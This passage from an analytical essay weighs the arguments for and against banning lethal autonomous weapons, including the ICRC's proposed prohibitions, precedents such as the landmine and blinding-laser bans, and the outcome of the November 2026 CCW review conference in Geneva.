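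The comparison with cars is incomplete because a driverless car that kills a pedestrian has failed, whereas a weapon that kills an enemy soldier has worked as intended. A good safety record would show that the weapon rarely kills the wrong people, but Garcia also objects to it killing its intended targets. But soldiers already kill people they have never considered individually, such as when they shell a position. If human dignity requires deliberation about each victim, much ordinary warfare violates it too. Campaigners can answer that at least a person chose to shell that position, but that choice involves much less than the word "deliberation" suggests.

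### A weapon that holds its fire near people

Anderson and Waxman expect law-abiding states to avoid the hardest problems at first by giving weapons simple rules. Their example is a weapon that may not fire, or must ask an operator, if it identifies any person within a set radius of the target. A weapon that never fires in that case is still autonomous, but its designers do not intend it to kill anyone.

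Distinction becomes much easier because the weapon does not need to tell soldiers from civilians. It holds its fire for the child with the toy gun as it would for anyone else. It still has to recognise a military object, since an empty school bus would pass the radius test. Proportionality is also simpler when the likely harm is mostly damage to property. Garcia's objection about policing largely no longer applies, because the weapon cannot shoot at a suspect.

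A weapon limited to targets with no people in them would also avoid most of Garcia's moral objection, as it is hard to see how destroying an unattended radar offends human dignity. But tanks usually have crews, so a weapon that followed this rule literally would have to leave most of them alone, along with many other targets that armies want to destroy.

The worry about responsibility still applies, but less strongly. Sensors will miss some people, such as a family in a cellar, and nobody will have decided to kill them. But somebody chose the radius and accepted a certain rate of missed detections, and an investigator can ask whether those choices were reasonable. The worry about easier wars remains just as strong, because a weapon that seems to endanger nobody may be the most tempting to use.

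Human Rights Watch answers examples like this one by pointing to cluster munitions. Their defenders used to say that an army could lawfully fire them at an isolated military target in the desert, but armies used them in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. The radius weapon is somewhat different because the restriction is built into the machine, but a user could set the radius to zero. Anderson and colleagues themselves say that anyone who can build a nearly autonomous weapon can probably reprogram it to remove the human role, and a safety radius would be no harder to remove.

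Garcia's remaining case against this weapon is therefore mostly a prediction about how armies would use it. That prediction could justify a precautionary ban, but existing law gives little reason to prohibit the weapon as described.

### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The ICRC, which Garcia calls the guardian of humanitarian law, wants new rules but not a ban on all autonomous weapons. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), written for the November 2026 CCW review conference, explains that existing law restricts these weapons but "does not provide all the answers". The ICRC would prohibit two kinds and limit what armies may target with the rest, and where and when they may use them.

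ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes two prohibitions. The first, already in the draft text the governments were considering, covers weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. The second, which the ICRC wanted to add, covers weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not risk serious violations, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects them to spread to policing, where their use would probably violate human rights law.

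This argument comes close to Garcia's conclusion about killing people, but it doesn't depend on her claim that no machine could ever be good enough. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has objected on moral grounds, calling it "morally repugnant" for machines to take lives without human control (Al-Monitor, 2026).

The ICRC and Garcia would ban different weapons. An offensive weapon that finds and attacks unattended radars would violate her proposed ban but not the ICRC's. An automated sentry gun that shoots intruders at a border would violate the ICRC's ban, but hers might permit it as a defensive weapon. A weapon that finds and attacks tanks is a harder case for both. The ICRC would allow it because its target is an object, even though the crew may die. Allowing it is hard to reconcile with Garcia's principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions.

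The ICRC also wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A bus may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon, and a weapon that recognises buses cannot distinguish between the two uses. Earlier versions of the draft included the limit on targets, but it was gone by the summer of 2026. During the week of the November conference, the ICRC was still pressing states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to preserve "meaningful human control". The talks ended with no firm commitment to new rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

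The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia shows why the missing limit matters. If the Ukrainian experts are right, the drone was searching for objects such as propane tanks. A ban on weapons that target people might not have covered it, but a rule letting autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature would have prohibited its use.

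## Could a ban work, and does it need American leadership?

### How much to prohibit

Garcia proposed banning only offensive weapons, a narrower ban than her campaign allies wanted. Soon afterwards, in July 2015, leading researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence called for a similar ban in an open letter, which Garcia quotes in her 2016 article. They wanted to ban "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

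Negotiators of such a ban would have to define "offensive", but whether a machine is offensive can depend on where it is used. A drone that attacks vehicles approaching an army's own trenches is defensive, but the same drone running the same software becomes offensive if the army sends it 20 kilometres forward. A total ban would avoid this problem, but it might prohibit some missile shields, depending on whether shooting down a crewed aircraft counts as a machine's decision to kill.

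In the 2016 article, Garcia observes that earlier treaties mostly targeted types of weapon because of the harm they did, and says that a treaty on autonomous weapons should instead prohibit giving machines the authority to kill. That principle makes no exception for defence, so it fits the campaigners' total ban better than her 2015 proposal.

### Four reasons a treaty might fail

One of Anderson and Waxman's four reasons for expecting a treaty to fail, whatever its scope, is that the states most likely to use the weapons will not accept it. They add that some of America's friends would like it to adopt new weapons faster, because they expect America's adversaries to have fewer scruples. The prediction about refusals has held up well. The United States, Russia and Israel all opposed binding rules in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting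 autonomous weapons* (2026). But Garcia was trying to persuade the United States to support a ban, so its refusal does not show that a treaty with American support would fail.

Another reason they give is that automation arrives gradually, so states will never agree on which weapons a treaty prohibits. But a treaty could set a clear rule that a person must act before every shot. In their example of the robot scout, this rule would allow the first version, where an operator pulls the trigger, and prohibit the two later ones.

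A ban might still prohibit the wrong machines. An operator with four seconds and a blurred picture will probably fire whenever the robot flags something, while one with ten minutes to veto a shot can think about it. A robot more autonomous than either of these, but which stops and asks its operator before the shots most likely to kill civilians, could be safer than one that allows only a brief veto.

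This is a reason to choose the line carefully, but it does not show that no line is possible. Laws often draw lines across a gradual scale. Anderson and Waxman themselves mention the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which prohibited certain munitions weighing less than 400 grams. A 399-gram shell is hardly crueller than a 401-gram one, but the limit is easy to check because anyone can weigh a shell. Checking a limit on autonomy is harder, because the three robots might be identical machines with different settings, and an inspector would need to know which setting an army uses.

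That leads to their argument that cheating is a danger for any weapons treaty, and a greater one when the technology also has civilian uses. Yet they say that the ban on poison gas survived the twentieth century with "very considerable effectiveness", and many of the chemicals needed for gas have civilian uses too. A treaty can therefore be worth having even if some states could cheat. Gas leaves physical traces, though, which a change of software may not.

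Anderson and Waxman's last reason is that a ban could rule out weapons that would have spared civilians. If it also covered research, nobody would find out what those weapons could have done. In their view, supporters of a ban must take responsibility for that risk.

Armies would probably lose less under a ban than its critics fear. The critics think a robot scout might help soldiers tell threats from civilians even in its first version, which leaves the trigger to a person. An army could keep that benefit under a ban. It would lose only the advantages of removing the person, which matter most when the operator is too slow or the enemy has jammed the link. Negotiators could also allow research and prohibit use, but then every member would be close to having the weapon if the treaty collapsed.

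### Shared norms instead of a treaty

Anderson and Waxman would begin with the Pentagon's weapons reviews. They would involve lawyers from the research stage, because officials are reluctant to abandon a design they have spent heavily on. The United States would publish the legal principles it applies and as much as it could about its testing procedures. It would show test results to allies, if not to the public, and invite other governments and their engineers to compare practices.

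They suggest the Tallinn Manual as a model, in which legal experts set out how existing law applies to cyber warfare. Over time, common standards could become the basis for export controls. They also hope that shared expectations would make it diplomatically damaging for an adversary to build or sell unlawful weapons.

Guidelines are easier to revise than a treaty, which helps when the technology changes quickly. But the objection about unwilling states also applies to guidelines, because a government that would refuse to sign a treaty has little reason to follow American best practice. A government that signed a treaty would at least have accepted an obligation. Under guidelines, outsiders would also have to trust tests they cannot see, and Anderson and Waxman acknowledge that defence officials' instinct will be to say very little.

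The United States later tried something close to this. In January 2023 the Pentagon revised its directive but kept the requirement for senior officials to review autonomous weapons. The following month, the State Department launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states eventually endorsed. It calls for legal reviews, testing and training, but creates no legal obligations and does not ban any weapon. Russia and China, the main rivals of the United States, did not endorse it. The United States had taken the lead, as Garcia wanted, but had followed the approach her opponents recommended.

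### What earlier bans suggest

Garcia concedes in her 2016 article that history "works against preventive norm making", because campaigns usually need evidence of harm and states dislike banning weapons in advance. She gives two exceptions, the bans on expanding bullets in 1899 and blinding lasers in 1998.

The 1899 declaration banning expanding bullets, which flatten or burst inside the body, is a poor example of a preventive ban because British troops had already used such bullets in colonial wars in the 1890s. It is a better example of a ban without American leadership. Britain joined only in 1907 and the United States never did, yet the rule became a lasting part of the law of war.

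Blinding lasers are a better precedent for Garcia. CCW members adopted the ban in October 1995, before any army had fielded the weapons, and it took effect in 1998, which is why Garcia dates it to 1998. Sweden and the Red Cross had pressed for a ban for years while the United States resisted. Then, weeks before the agreement, the Pentagon announced that it would not use lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ban needed American consent, but most of the leadership came from others.

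The laser ban was also narrow. It covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. This partly supports Garcia's decision to ask for a ban only on offensive systems. But armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, whereas Russia and Ukraine are both testing autonomous drones for use against each other.

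The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is the strongest evidence against Garcia's view that only the United States could lead. In 1996, parties to the CCW agreed only to tighten its restrictions on mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a total ban outside the CCW, and they finished it the next year. The United States left the final negotiations after failing to win exceptions, including one for Korea, but more than 160 states joined the treaty.

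The treaty also influenced American policy. The United States largely stopped using these mines after the 1991 Gulf War and at times restricted them further, though in 2024 it approved sending some to Ukraine. Anderson and Waxman accept that many people consider the treaty a success but call it "very much the exception rather than the rule". They point out that earlier bans on submarines and military aircraft eroded once those weapons proved useful.

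Recent events give their warning more weight. Russia never joined the landmine treaty and has laid mines across Ukraine. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

A treaty without the great powers can therefore reduce the use of a weapon, make it disreputable and discourage its sale, but it does much less to protect a country from a powerful neighbour that hasn't joined. Garcia's case to Washington was about security, so she needed a treaty that would restrain America's rivals. American participation matters much more for that purpose than it did for the landmine ban. Her claim that no other country could lead is still too strong. The precedents support only the claim that other countries can start a ban but will struggle to bind the great powers unless at least some of those powers agree.

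### From 2016 to 2026

In December 2016 CCW members created the formal Group of Governmental Experts that campaigners had wanted. The group first met in 2017, and in 2019 it agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. In 2023 the members told the group to work on elements of an instrument but left open whether it would be binding.

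The UN General Assembly also took up the subject. It votes by majority, so no single country can block a resolution. More than 150 states voted for resolutions on autonomous weapons in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The resolutions expressed concern and arranged further discussions, but did not ban anything. The United States voted for the first two and against the third, while Russia voted against all three.

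By September 2026 the expert group had a text that all 128 CCW members could accept. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, welcomed it as a breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Reuters that the United States and Russia had weakened the text.

American officials no longer rely on the argument that a decision would be premature. The Straits Times reports that they now say international law already provides a framework for governing warfare, and that they prefer guidelines to binding rules. Anderson and Waxman made a similar argument in 2013. The American conclusion has hardly changed since Garcia wrote, even though the weapons were hypothetical then and are now deadly.

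### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for a review conference that was due to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to ABC News.

The conference's chair, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, proposed spending two years negotiating a legally binding protocol. The United States proposed five years of talks leading to a non-binding agreement. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters that Britain, Germany and France wanted to negotiate an instrument but leave open whether it would be legally binding.

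Russia caused trouble from the first day of the talks, when a dispute over observers' rights disrupted proceedings, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A senior Western diplomat had told Reuters beforehand that Russia planned to stop the European Union, which attends as an observer, from speaking. On the last day, Russian delegates repeatedly took the floor with objections and minor amendments. They and the Americans gathered around the chair as the deadline approached (The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026)).

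Most governments wanted a binding instrument but could not get one. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters put the number at about 100. But a draft on the final day contained only a request for members to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures".

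Delegates reached a deal that gives them until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, according to NPR's *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026). The deadline matches the chair's plan. As in the British, German and French plan, the deal leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. The United States did not get the five years it wanted or a commitment to a non-binding text, but it avoided a commitment to a binding one.

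People at the talks disagreed about how much this achieved. In a statement quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry said states had agreed to begin drafting an instrument and called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, told the Associated Press the delegates were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

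The mandate is a modest advance on the 2023 mandate because it moves from elements of an instrument to the instrument itself. But it leaves the same question open, and the consensus rule will still apply in 2028.

The result fits Garcia's view that American opposition is a serious obstacle. It is weaker evidence that American support would have been enough, because Russia also objected. Russia would probably have found it harder to hold out against the United States and about 100 other countries, but it would still have had a veto.

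Some campaigners now want to move negotiations out of the CCW, as the landmine negotiators did. The General Assembly could open negotiations by a vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could begin with most of the 98 states, but probably without the United States, Russia or Israel.

### Garcia's later answer

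In *The AI Military Race* (Oxford University Press, 2023), Garcia looks to networks of states, scientists and campaigners to set limits on military AI. Her 2016 article already gave an important role to "epistemic communities", groups of experts who advise governments on technical subjects, and cited the AI researchers' open letter as an example.

This changes her answer about who should lead. In 2015 she thought only the United States was strong enough to lead, but a network can begin without waiting for the US government to change its position. The campaign for a treaty has worked this way, with Austria, Brazil and other smaller states proposing negotiations while scientists and the Red Cross supplied arguments.

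Garcia still has a reason to turn to the United States. A network can draft a treaty and recruit members, but it has no obvious way to make a major military power join. By November 2026, the network campaigning for a ban had the support of about 100 governments and still could not get a mandate to negotiate binding rules.
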